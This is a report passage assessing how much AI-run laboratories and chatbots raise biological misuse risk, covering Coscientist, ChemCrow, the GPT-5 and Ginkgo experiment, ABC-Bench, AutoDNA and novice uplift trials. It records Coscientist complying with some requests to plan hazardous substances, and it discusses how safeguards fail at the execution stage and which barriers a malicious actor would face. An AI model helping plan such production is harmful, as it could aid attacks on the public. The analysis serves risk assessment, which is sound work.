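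Coscientist drew patterns with food dye, used a spectrophotometer to work out which dyes were where, and carried out two well-known types of chemical reaction. When it used the wrong command for a heating device, it checked the manual and corrected the code. People still moved the sample plates between instruments. In a run at a cloud laboratory, the code worked, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample.

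The team also checked Coscientist for dual use, meaning whether a system built for legitimate chemistry would help with harmful chemistry. It refused most requests to plan the production of controlled or hazardous substances, often only after a web search, but complied with some. Nobody tested the plans experimentally, so the check provides evidence about what the system would agree to do but hardly any about whether its plans would have worked.

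ChemCrow, by Bran, Cox and colleagues, gave GPT-4 a set of 18 tools, including literature search, reaction planning and safety checks. It used IBM's cloud-connected robotic platform to make an insect repellent and three catalysts. When the platform could not carry out a procedure as written, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the platform accepted it. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 alone, but GPT-4, when used as a grader, could not tell ChemCrow's answers from clearly wrong ones. Assessors should therefore be wary of letting a language model grade laboratory plans.

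Both systems made a few known products by known methods. This showed that a language model could operate the equipment, but neither system used its own laboratory results to guide a long search for something better.

### One cycle of the GPT-5 and Ginkgo experiment

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a search of this kind. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins in a mixture that includes the contents of broken-up cells, so nobody has to keep cells alive. The test protein was harmless and glows green.

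Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a cycle with six parts:

1. GPT-5 designs a plate, a plastic tray with 384 small wells. It chooses 78 recipes and repeats each one in four wells. The other wells hold samples for comparison.
2. A program checks the format of the design. It rejects any plate that breaks the rules on layout, repeats, volumes or available ingredients.
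3. Ginkgo's software converts the accepted design into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots mix the ingredients and store the plate, usually for 20 hours. An instrument then measures how brightly each well glows, which indicates how much protein it contains.
5. Software converts the readings into yields and sends them to GPT-5.
6. GPT-5 analyses the results, writes an entry in a laboratory notebook and designs the next batch of plates.

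The system ran this cycle six times, from Step 0 to Step 5. In Step 0, GPT-5 had no earlier results, so it relied on what it had learned in training.

The team relied heavily on the format check to screen GPT-5's designs, and asked for twice as many as it needed because some would fail. Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that ran the robots, and GPT-5 could only choose recipes within limits the staff had set. Of the 480 plates that ran, only two had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to exceed the permitted volume, and in the other it made a unit conversion error that left every well with only two ingredients.

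The error rate of two in 480, less than 1%, is for GPT-5 and the checker together. A user without a checker would also have had to deal with the designs it rejected. To judge how much of the reliability comes from the model, an assessor needs to know how many designs the checker rejected.

In the first three rounds, the team also tried to pick out the best designs before running them by having another language model, acting as a senior scientist, score each one. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, so only the experiments could reliably show which recipes were good. Results continued to improve in two later rounds without any scoring.

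### Where the cheaper protein came from

The best previous result was $698 per gram, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. GPT-5's cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less, and yielded 27% more. These figures come from small tubes that people prepared by hand. The same recipes produced much less in the plates that the robots used, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture.

| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (grams per litre) | Yield in 384-well plates (grams per litre) |
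|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford benchmark | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |
| GPT-5's cheapest | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5's most consistent | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |

A closed-loop laboratory improves whatever its instruments measure, so people had to check whether the improvement held up elsewhere. In this case it did, though the ranking of the recipes changed. The cheapest recipe made about ten times as much protein in a tube as in a plate.

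The 40% fall in cost per gram came from both a cheaper mixture and a higher protein yield. The benchmark mixture cost $1,676 per litre. GPT-5's mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre at $422 per gram, so it cost about $1,283 per litre, or 23% less. It also made 27% more protein. Dividing 0.77 by 1.27 gives about 0.6, so each gram cost about 60% as much as before.

Most of the saving per litre (about $330 of roughly $390, by a rough calculation from the published figures) came from using less cell extract and DNA, which together account for over 90% of the benchmark's cost. GPT-5 didn't choose those amounts, because the robots added a fixed amount of each to every well. GPT-5's contribution was to find combinations of the cheaper ingredients that raised the yield even with less extract and DNA.

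Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices as the Stanford team but took the benchmark's yield from that team's paper, so some of the difference in yield could also come from how the two laboratories prepared their materials. Jewett himself told Scientific American, "Honestly, it's a pretty big deal." In June, Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) noted that Smith and colleagues' paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

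### 36,000 reactions or 29,527

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith and colleagues give the same totals for the whole project but count only 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in the six rounds. The roughly 6,500 recipes and 100 plates missing from the second count could be trial runs, repeats in other formats or plates with unusable data, but their paper's main account does not explain the difference.

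The difference is at least plausible, because the 480 plates held an average of 62 different recipes each and the other 100 would have held about 65. A smaller discrepancy remains. The figures for the individual steps add up to 480 plates but only 28,008 recipes. For a threat model, 29,527 is the safer figure for the number of recipes the closed loop tested.

Both totals count distinct recipes. At four wells per recipe, 36,000 recipes would fill 144,000 wells, which fits the almost 150,000 data points the team says it collected. The whole project took six months, so Scientific American's account of 36,000 tests in two months seems to combine the project's total with the length of its last three rounds.

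The tens of thousands of attempts far outnumber the thirty in the invented example, but they weren't independent attempts at a task that either succeeds or fails. Most tested slightly different mixtures, and many shared batches of ingredients, so a fault in one batch would have affected thousands of wells at once.

### The jump in Step 3

Results improved sharply in Step 3, when GPT-5 first found many recipes that beat the benchmark in plates. It had just received internet access, a computer and software for analysing data, so the improvement looks like strong evidence for the value of tools. But several other things changed at about the same time:

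- GPT-5 received the Stanford team's new paper, which described the recipe it had to beat.
- It received much more data from each experiment, including raw readings, results from the comparison samples, dispensing errors and actual storage times.
- It gained access to the program that checked its designs.
- Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared the cell extract.
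- The team stopped using a language model to score the designs.

Any of these could have helped, and better extract could have raised the yield of every recipe, including the old ones. Smith and colleagues credit the combination. In describing the record, OpenAI's announcement mentions the computer, browser and papers, but not the better extract or DNA.

The team could have separated the causes without many more plates. It could have rerun the best recipes from Step 2 with the new materials, so that any gain would have come from the materials. It could then have asked GPT-5 for two sets of new designs based on the same data, one with the tools and one without, and tested both with the new materials. A third set, designed with the Stanford paper but no other tools, would have shown how much of the improvement came from reading about the leading recipe.

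Before it received the Stanford paper, GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients that turned out to be important in that paper. This is evidence that the model had useful knowledge, but it doesn't show how much the tools added later.

The main comparison, with an earlier result from Stanford, also does not show how much a language model adds to a robotic laboratory. Other teams had already used machine learning to improve cell-free protein synthesis, and ordinary optimisation software with the same robots and 480 plates might also have found a cheaper recipe. A comparison with that software would be a better measure of GPT-5's contribution.

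### What people still did

Smith and colleagues write that human intervention in the experiments was mainly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That describes the routine running of the laboratory. Over the whole project, people also:

- chose the goal, the test protein and the measure of success;
- wrote the robots' programs, the format check and the software that passed data to GPT-5;
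- made the cell extract and obtained the DNA;
- changed the stock solutions and tested them by hand when the robots dispensed them inaccurately;
- bought ingredients that GPT-5 requested, where they were for sale;
- prepared the tubes that produced the headline result;
- guided GPT-5's summary of the findings and checked its calculations.

In Step 0, GPT-5 noted in its notebook that the data showed wells with the same recipe often gave very different yields, with variation of over 40%. Fixing this took people with practical experience, who adjusted the solutions and reduced the typical variation to 17%.

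An AI-run laboratory can't always get the materials its model requests. GPT-5 suggested various enzymes that might have reduced the cost further, but the team couldn't buy most of them and left them out.

OpenAI acknowledges that people had to improve the procedures and handle the materials, and that the result covers one protein and one production method. When the team tried one of its recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI also says the work may have implications for biosecurity.

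### Writing instructions for a laboratory robot

Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' programs, but a user without such staff would need the model to write them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could program an inexpensive liquid handler to join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Software then checked each program for the right volumes, equipment and movements, with partial credit for each part.

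Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored a perfect 1.00 in all ten runs. The other six models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Nine human experts, most of them biologists with doctorates, averaged 0.20.

The gap reflects programming skill more than laboratory skill. The experts had at least two years' experience with the programming language, but some still made coding errors. They had up to five hours and couldn't use AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on earlier tasks might have improved the experts' scores. Many molecular biologists who would struggle to program the robot could presumably do the same procedure by hand, so the result doesn't mean that models are five times as good as experts at joining DNA.

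The team then tried the skill on a real robot, using OpenAI's older o4-mini-high. A human assistant photographed the robot's work surface with a webcam, told the model which wells held the materials, and gave it the instructions from a commercial kit. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program. When the program wouldn't start, the assistant sent back the exact error message, and one correction was enough each time. The team confirmed by sequencing the DNA that all three experiments had succeeded.

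Three successes in three attempts is encouraging but gives only an imprecise estimate of the model's success rate. A system that succeeds half the time would succeed in all three attempts one time in eight, and the data don't rule out a true success rate below 40%. The kit also included a test sample that the manufacturer supplies to check that the method works, so the materials were about as dependable as they could be.

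The real robot gave better results than the simulation had. Liu and colleagues think this is because the human assistant kept returning error messages until the program ran, whereas agents working alone didn't always test their programs in the simulator. Passing on an error message takes no biological training, so this kind of help would be easy to replace. The photographs' contribution is less clear because the team did not run the experiment without them. The model needed to know where the equipment was, but the assistant could have typed that in.

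Models rarely refused the robot task, and only GPT-5.4 declined any requests. The task looks like ordinary laboratory work, and a request like it usually would be. On another *ABC-Bench* task, about the screening of DNA orders, models generally did worse and several refused every request. Safeguards that respond to obviously dangerous requests may therefore do little at the execution stage, where many steps are the same for harmless and harmful projects.

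Joining DNA with a kit is only one procedure. Jiang et al. (2026) built ProtoPilot, a group of agents that turns biological procedures into code and physical experiments. They also built a test of 294 tasks based on 98 expert procedures. A test this broad helps an assessor judge whether a model's success depends on a familiar method.

### AutoDNA and its 9,365 steps

AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives the model more of the work that Ginkgo left to people. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how six agents divide this work. Four handle planning, which includes designing the procedure, reading the scientific literature, tracking materials and suggesting improvements. The other two write the control code, run it and check the results.

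The agents control the instruments through simple named commands, such as "set the temperature" and "start", rather than controlling the motors directly. One agent reads each instrument's documentation and turns the instrument's functions into these commands, each with a description in ordinary language. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the agent that writes code produced working instructions for several instruments when it had this layer of commands, but only a vague outline that no machine could run when it didn't. The result resembles the one for hacking agents that could issue broad commands, except that here a model built much of the layer.

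In the team's largest demonstration, AutoDNA converted a short quotation into 78 short DNA sequences, made and stored them, then read them back and recovered the original words. The run took 162.9 hours and 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments, and people only had to refill the materials. *Nature* published a later version of the work in November 2026. 中村 (2026) reports 11,382 machine operations for that version in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, an article on the Japanese site WirelessWire News.

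A run of this length requires very dependable equipment. If every one of the 9,365 steps had to succeed and each had a 99.9% chance, the whole run would succeed about once in 12,000 tries. To have an even chance of finishing, each step would need to succeed about 99.993% of the time. The requirement is lower if the system can repeat a failed step or correct errors in the data. Even so, a robot that succeeds at 92.5% of household tasks is far less reliable than such a run requires. AutoDNA's instruments can be much more reliable because they repeat a few fixed movements in positions that never change.

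AutoDNA also improved a procedure by itself. Over four rounds of changes, it raised the share of DNA molecules that gained the right unit at each stage from 93.0% to 98.0%, about as good as a result human experts had achieved. AutoDNA then tried to save time, but stopped when the yield fell slightly.

However, the sequences were only eight units long. At the team's final success rate of 97.7% per unit, about 83% of eight-unit sequences are complete, but only about 10% of 100-unit sequences would be. The number of machine operations is therefore a poor measure of how difficult a product the laboratory can make.

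Wu and colleagues present AutoDNA as a service for people without expertise, who would describe what they want in ordinary language, but their demonstrations don't include a trial with such users. 中村 points out that people still restock and maintain the equipment, and that the system has carried out particular experiments on equipment set up for those experiments.

### A common way to connect instruments

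Building a system like AutoDNA takes a lot of engineering because instruments from different manufacturers seldom work together. Fortune reported that Anthropic released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for AI agents to operate physical devices, in August 2026 (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic claims the standard cuts the time to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

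The standard adds a driver, a piece of software that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver accepts the same simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. Each driver also includes a plain-language description of the device, including what it can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Some of this information would otherwise be in a paper manual or known only to the person who usually runs the machine, so the description gives a model a little tacit knowledge it can use.

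Early users report practical gains. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one type of experiment about three times faster when an agent coordinated equipment attached to three incompatible computers. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent developed software that restores a laser to the right frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. These are the users' own accounts of early projects, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

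In another test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and tried again. It needed this visual feedback to learn the task, but it then wrote a script that aligned the laser without further reasoning from the model. An assessor who switches off the model and finds that the equipment still works shouldn't conclude that the model contributed nothing.

The standard does not give a model good physical judgement. At the biotechnology company Genentech, foaming samples caused errors. Foam is easy for a person at the bench to notice, but researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the problem was physical rather than a software bug.

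The standard works with any model, and Anthropic plans to make it open source. Once it does, Claude's refusals will offer no protection when somebody connects a different model. The safety limits in a driver mainly prevent damage and accidents, but an instrument working within its normal temperature range can still be part of a harmful project. Anthropic says it is developing further safety tests and protections against misuse, and will publish guidance when it releases the standard.

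### What carries over to harmful work

None of these systems has carried out harmful work, so an assessor has to judge how closely a step in a harmful project resembles the work these systems have done. Four conditions explain much of their success, and a harmful project may meet only some of them.

Ginkgo's robots could measure the brightness of thousands of wells within about a day. Slower tests give a system fewer chances to learn from its results. Six rounds would involve six days of waiting if each test took a day, but half a year if each took a month. More robots would let the system try more designs in each round but wouldn't shorten the wait.

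The signal also has to measure the right thing. Brightness is a good measure of how much of a glowing protein a well contains, but a harmful property may have no comparably quick measure, or none that an actor could use without danger to themselves. Making 30,000 attempts is of little use if the system can't identify which ones worked. This requirement probably limits closed loops most in projects that need a new design, and least where the actor only has to produce more of something easy to measure.

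Ginkgo's experiment, *ABC-Bench* and AutoDNA all relied on published procedures. This limitation is less reassuring than the need for a fast signal, because many of the steps toward causing harm are also ordinary laboratory procedures with good instructions. *ABC-Bench* suggests that models can already turn such instructions into working robot programs.

In every experiment, people supplied suitable materials, and at Ginkgo they also improved the materials. A robot, like a person, cannot run an experiment if a necessary ingredient is missing. In terms of the earlier calculation, these laboratories can raise e and n but have shown almost no effect on M, the chance of obtaining materials.

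Ginkgo's staff wanted GPT-5 to succeed, and they fixed its solutions, bought its ingredients and noticed its mistakes. Staff who suspected a customer of planning harm would presumably stop the work, so a malicious actor using someone else's laboratory would have to hide the project's purpose from its staff. An actor with a private robot wouldn't need to hide the purpose, but would have to work without the staff's help. Whether a malicious actor could get access to either kind of laboratory is a separate question, which depends on physical and commercial barriers.

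A state programme could meet the last two conditions with its own suppliers and technicians, so these experiments are better evidence of what AI could add to a well-equipped organisation than of what it could do for a beginner working alone. The closest evidence about beginners is the *ABC-Bench* demonstration, which used an inexpensive robot and an assistant who mostly took photographs and passed on messages. But it also used a kit, a ready supply of materials and a routine procedure.

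Physical faults make the transfer even harder. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples among the problems of biological experiments run by agents. These failures occur in clusters, so repeating the experiment can't fix them. Simulated tests suggest that general-purpose robots won't soon take over the technician's work either. In *AutoBio*, Lan (2026) found significant gaps in precise handling and visual reasoning when leading robot models attempted biology laboratory tasks.

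Claims of success need checking too. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, combines robots with an AI agent to make new materials. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the lab's researchers reported in 2023 that it had made dozens within days, but later had to correct the paper after outside scientists questioned the results. A closed-loop system that misinterprets its own measurements can report steady progress while making very little, and only someone outside the system is likely to notice.

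An assessor could measure how much each condition matters by making a harmless task like Ginkgo's harder in one way at a time. They could delay the results by two weeks, withhold the published method, include one faulty batch of ingredients, or limit the staff to loading plates exactly as instructed. If the system still reached its goal with a faulty batch and staff who only followed instructions, that would be much stronger evidence than any published demonstration for expecting similar results from a malicious user.

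## Checking results against human trials and physical barriers

Ginkgo's staff adjusted GPT-5's solutions and bought its ingredients, but people who ask a chatbot for help with an experiment usually have no such staff. To find out whether a model with high test scores helps these people, researchers run uplift studies, which usually compare people using the model with a group that has only the internet.

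Novices in these trials gained a great deal from a chatbot when they wrote a plan or answered questions at a computer, but much less, and possibly nothing, when they did laboratory work. An assessor who saw only the computer-based results would probably overestimate what a beginner can do with a chatbot, but the laboratory result is also easy to misread.

### Writing a plan

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for an advanced biology experiment. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who used only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit was large even at the low end.

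Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times the chance. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, this ratio would mean that about 20% of the AI group did. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 54%, and if half did, about 82%. AISI gives the ratio without the two success rates, so the gain could have been 15 percentage points or more than 30.

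AISI scores plans for this kind of work out of ten, and a plan that scores below five lacks at least one essential component. It also tested selected AI-written plans in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. These tests are good evidence that the plans can work when skilled people carry them out, but they don't show that the novices could have done so.

### Answering questions at a computer

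*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of biology problems, some allowing up to 13 hours of work. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using several leading models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each did a long computing task with or without the models.

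The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is also an odds ratio, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On one set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the extra time may explain some of the novices' lead.

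Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices seem to have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. They were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely sure. A person who acts on a wrong answer in a laboratory may lose a week's work before finding the mistake.

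In one long task, the advantage disappeared, with the group without models scoring 58% and the group with them 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everybody the published paper that contained the key method, which may explain why AI added so little. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is only weak evidence. If their explanation is right, some of the benefit in other tasks came from models helping people find information, and that benefit would be smaller for an actor who already had the right paper.

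### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls it the largest and longest in-person trial of its kind.

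The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks with harmless materials: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that does not cause disease, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The team told them what to achieve but not how. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included things they didn't need, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

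The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did not show the large benefit that the computer-based studies found, but a difference of one person is no evidence that AI made the novices perform worse.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this comparison is weaker because different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group.

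Assembling DNA went less well. Participants in the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones because the models' recommendations were often wrong.

### What the trial could have detected

The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The work was much harder than the team or the panel had expected, and with only nine successes in total, the trial provided little evidence about the effect of AI on completion.

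Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial's power was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and about 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Doubling the odds would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. The trial would have missed an improvement of that size almost two times in three. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to detect it four times out of five.

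If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the work by 4.7, as it did for AISI's written plans, about 25% of the AI group would have finished. By a rough calculation, this trial would have detected an effect that large about nine times in ten. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit for novices using those models under those conditions, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

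After the trial, the team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce successes by about a quarter or multiply them by more than two and a half. They estimated an 85.5% chance that AI provides some benefit.

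The team estimates a combined gain of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applying 1.42 to each of the three core tasks would give 2.9. One reason not to use the same multiplier for every task is that easy tasks leave little room for improvement. More than half of the internet group could already grow cells, so no amount of help could have doubled their success rate.

### Why the results can all be true

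The studies counted different things as success.

| Study | What counted as success | Internet only | With AI | Reported effect and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A feasible written plan | not given | not given | 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers and computer work | about 5% | over 17% | 4.16 times the odds (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 times the chance (0.24 to 2.62) |
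| Hong and colleagues, combined estimate | One typical laboratory task | varied by task | varied by task | 1.42 times the chance (0.74 to 2.62) |

AI can greatly improve novices' planning while enabling very few more of them to finish the work. Suppose that AI raises the share of novices with a feasible plan from 20% to 54%, and that one in ten people with such a plan has the manual skill to finish. The share who finish then rises from 2% to 5.4%. In a trial the size of the one Hong and colleagues ran, one or two people would succeed without AI and about four with it, a difference too small to detect reliably.

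The internet group also had eight weeks to find instructions that a chatbot could provide on the first day. AI might give people a head start that matters less as the weeks pass, because both groups then have to learn the same physical skills. The laboratory data fit this explanation fairly well. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on every step except the last one in assembling DNA. With more time, the AI group might have completed more tasks, or people in both groups might have stayed stuck at the same steps.

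AISI reports more success in its own laboratory studies, where novices completed hard tasks with access to a model. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship between how heavily participants used AI and their success at growing cells. AISI has published few details of its studies, and the novices who used the model more may have succeeded because they were more determined. The randomised trial deserves more weight for now, although a full account of AISI's experiments could change that.

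### Photographs and demonstrations

The laboratory trial is a poor test of what a model's ability to interpret images adds, because Hong and colleagues assigned people only by whether they had AI, not by whether they used images. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, which covered image features, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

Participants who uploaded more pictures were no more successful at growing cells. Pictures may still help, but people may be more likely to photograph an experiment when it has gone wrong, which would hide the benefit. To find out whether pictures help, a trial would have to assign some people to use text alone and others to send pictures.

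Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The internet group could therefore watch skilled people do the work as well as read instructions. A chatbot that can interpret a photograph still doesn't show a beginner how to hold a pipette. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality might convey such skills better, so the early results from smart glasses are more relevant to a threat model than another improvement in a chatbot's exam scores.

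The invented comparison of three systems assumed that images alone would double the chance of success at each attempt. The trial's best estimate for the entire benefit of a mid-2025 chatbot, including images, is a factor of 1.42 for a whole task. A doubling is within the estimate's interval but towards the upper end, so an assessor should want direct evidence before attributing that much to images.

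### Results from mid-2025

The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants could use models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The developers had switched off the safety classifiers that would have blocked some requests, so the classifiers don't explain the low success rate. Zhang and colleagues also tested models from about this time.

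Models have since become much better at interpreting laboratory images, especially when they can run code, and have begun to operate laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not reflect the worst case, or what happens when other tools automate the laboratory work. They studied people using a chatbot, not a system like the one Ginkgo and OpenAI built. No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published.

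A post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains why such results arrive late. Someone who helped run the trial wrote the post. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers launched four new leading models during the trial, and they usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. The post proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster computer-based tests are still a good guide.

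That proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten its safeguards. A developer can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so evidence that arrives six months after release is too late to prevent access.

The post also points out that the trial covered only novices. A team of experts working on something new would be harder to recruit, and harder to measure because nobody could define success exactly in advance. The 1.42 estimate should not go into a threat model about experts or states.

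### What the researchers supplied

Even a novice who completed all three tasks would not have completed a real project. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and tested the tasks separately. They also simplified some of the work, particularly DNA assembly. The trial covers parts of planning and execution in the earlier calculation but leaves out M, the chance of obtaining materials.

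Participants also found the time more easily than most people would. The team paid them by the hour for 39 sessions, which totaled 156 hours over eight weeks, and 84% of the 153 who started attended at least 35 sessions. A lone actor would not be paid, and Righetti estimated that only about a third of the people who put a month into a harmful project would continue for three. A chatbot can shorten the time spent looking for instructions, but it doesn't make cells grow faster.

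The participants also had no reason to hide their work. They asked the staff for materials and worked in a shared laboratory. Someone planning harm has to hide their purpose from suppliers, colleagues, neighbours and the police throughout the work, and each failed attempt prolongs it. The need for secrecy may therefore reduce the number of attempts they can make, as well as their chance of getting materials.

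On the other hand, the team barred participants from studying outside the sessions and from asking anyone for help, while a determined real group could divide the work, practise for a year and recruit somebody with experience. The trial's success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what such a group could achieve.

Forecasters seem to think these other obstacles matter a great deal. When Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them to suppose that a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, they expected a human-caused outbreak to be only twice as likely. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits a route with several necessary stages, where a large gain at one stage leaves the others as difficult as before.

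### How many cloud laboratories there are

A cloud laboratory might remove the need for both manual skill and equipment, so it matters how many exist and who can use them. On Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*, Rob Reid claimed that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred". A 2025 RAND report identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that only a handful of commercial services are open to scientists or start-ups. It names Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo as the main ones, and says that Strateos has been moving towards installing its software at clients' sites.

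Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a cloud laboratory. A US government framework on DNA screening defines one as a highly automated laboratory that people can operate remotely by specifying experiments in software. A drug company's private facility could meet that definition without accepting outside customers. According to the essay, most of RAND's 15 organisations appear to be internal platforms of this kind.

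A threat model about an outsider only needs to count the handful of commercial services, but one about a dishonest employee or a state with its own facilities also needs to include the private platforms. Neither count measures the laboratories' capacity, since one large site may run more experiments than ten small ones.

Each cloud laboratory has its own software and a fixed set of instruments, so customers have to check that their experiment is compatible, write it in the required form and refine it with the laboratory's staff. Contracts with Emerald reportedly start above $250,000 a year. The effort is worthwhile mainly for testing a large number of molecules or repeating one procedure many times. For a small, unusual experiment, using a cloud laboratory probably isn't worth the effort, according to the essay.

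This makes today's services a poor substitute for the skills a lone beginner lacks. They better suit a funded organisation that wants a lot of data. According to the essay, using them to generate data for harmful biological design does carry real risks, but contract research organisations, where people do the experiments for the customer, are a greater concern for small specialised projects.

Another option is to buy a robot. Liquid handlers are available for about $16,000, and the *ABC-Bench* demonstration showed that a language model can write some of the code to run them. They still work with a limited range of other instruments, and the owner has to deal with hardware faults. Somebody also has to know what the robot should do and supply it with materials.

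Cloud laboratories may become easier to access. The Cloud LAB Act, a bill before the US Congress in March 2026, would have the National Science Foundation set up a national network of them. The aim is to give researchers better access to instruments and to produce data for training AI models, according to a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, *Cloud LAB Act*, 2026). Combined with standard ways of connecting instruments to models, such a network could weaken two of the essay's main reasons for reassurance, that there are few such services and that using them takes work.

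### Checks on customers and orders

Staff at cloud laboratories can ask what an experiment is for. Someone with a harmful project would have to explain it to them, and according to the essay, those conversations would probably be awkward. This protection depends on staff being involved in each order. If software eventually lets a customer's AI agent submit work without speaking to anyone, the laboratory will need formal checks to replace the questions its engineers ask now.

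Companies that make DNA to order already screen their orders, which offers a model for such checks. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes how a company compares the ordered sequence with a public database of known sequences. If the closest match is associated with a harmful pathogen, specialists at the company review the order. US guidance from 2010 recommends checking the customer, checking the sequence, and following up when either raises a concern.

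The two kinds of check catch different problems. A sequence check may show that an order from a respectable university needs extra care, while a customer check may show that the company behind an apparently ordinary order doesn't exist. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) covers the two checks in separate sections.

Cloud laboratories need a further check because they receive procedures as well as DNA, and the essay recommends screening both. A procedure is harder to judge than a sequence because harmless and harmful projects share many steps. The customer's identity and past orders may reveal more than any single set of instructions.

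These checks have limited legal force. The 2010 document is guidance, so it recommends screening but does not make it a crime to skip it. The later US framework defines cloud laboratories, but that definition does not by itself require them to check their customers. The essay, written soon after OpenAI announced the GPT-5 experiment, lists legislation among the safeguards that still need developing. The rules differ between countries and change with governments, so an assessor should record which ones bind the supplier on the date of the assessment and whether anyone enforces them.

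### Equipment that never crosses a border

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain equipment, materials, software or technical knowledge abroad. They can delay a state programme that needs a specialised machine, or reveal the programme to the authorities. They do less to stop somebody who buys ordinary equipment within their own country.

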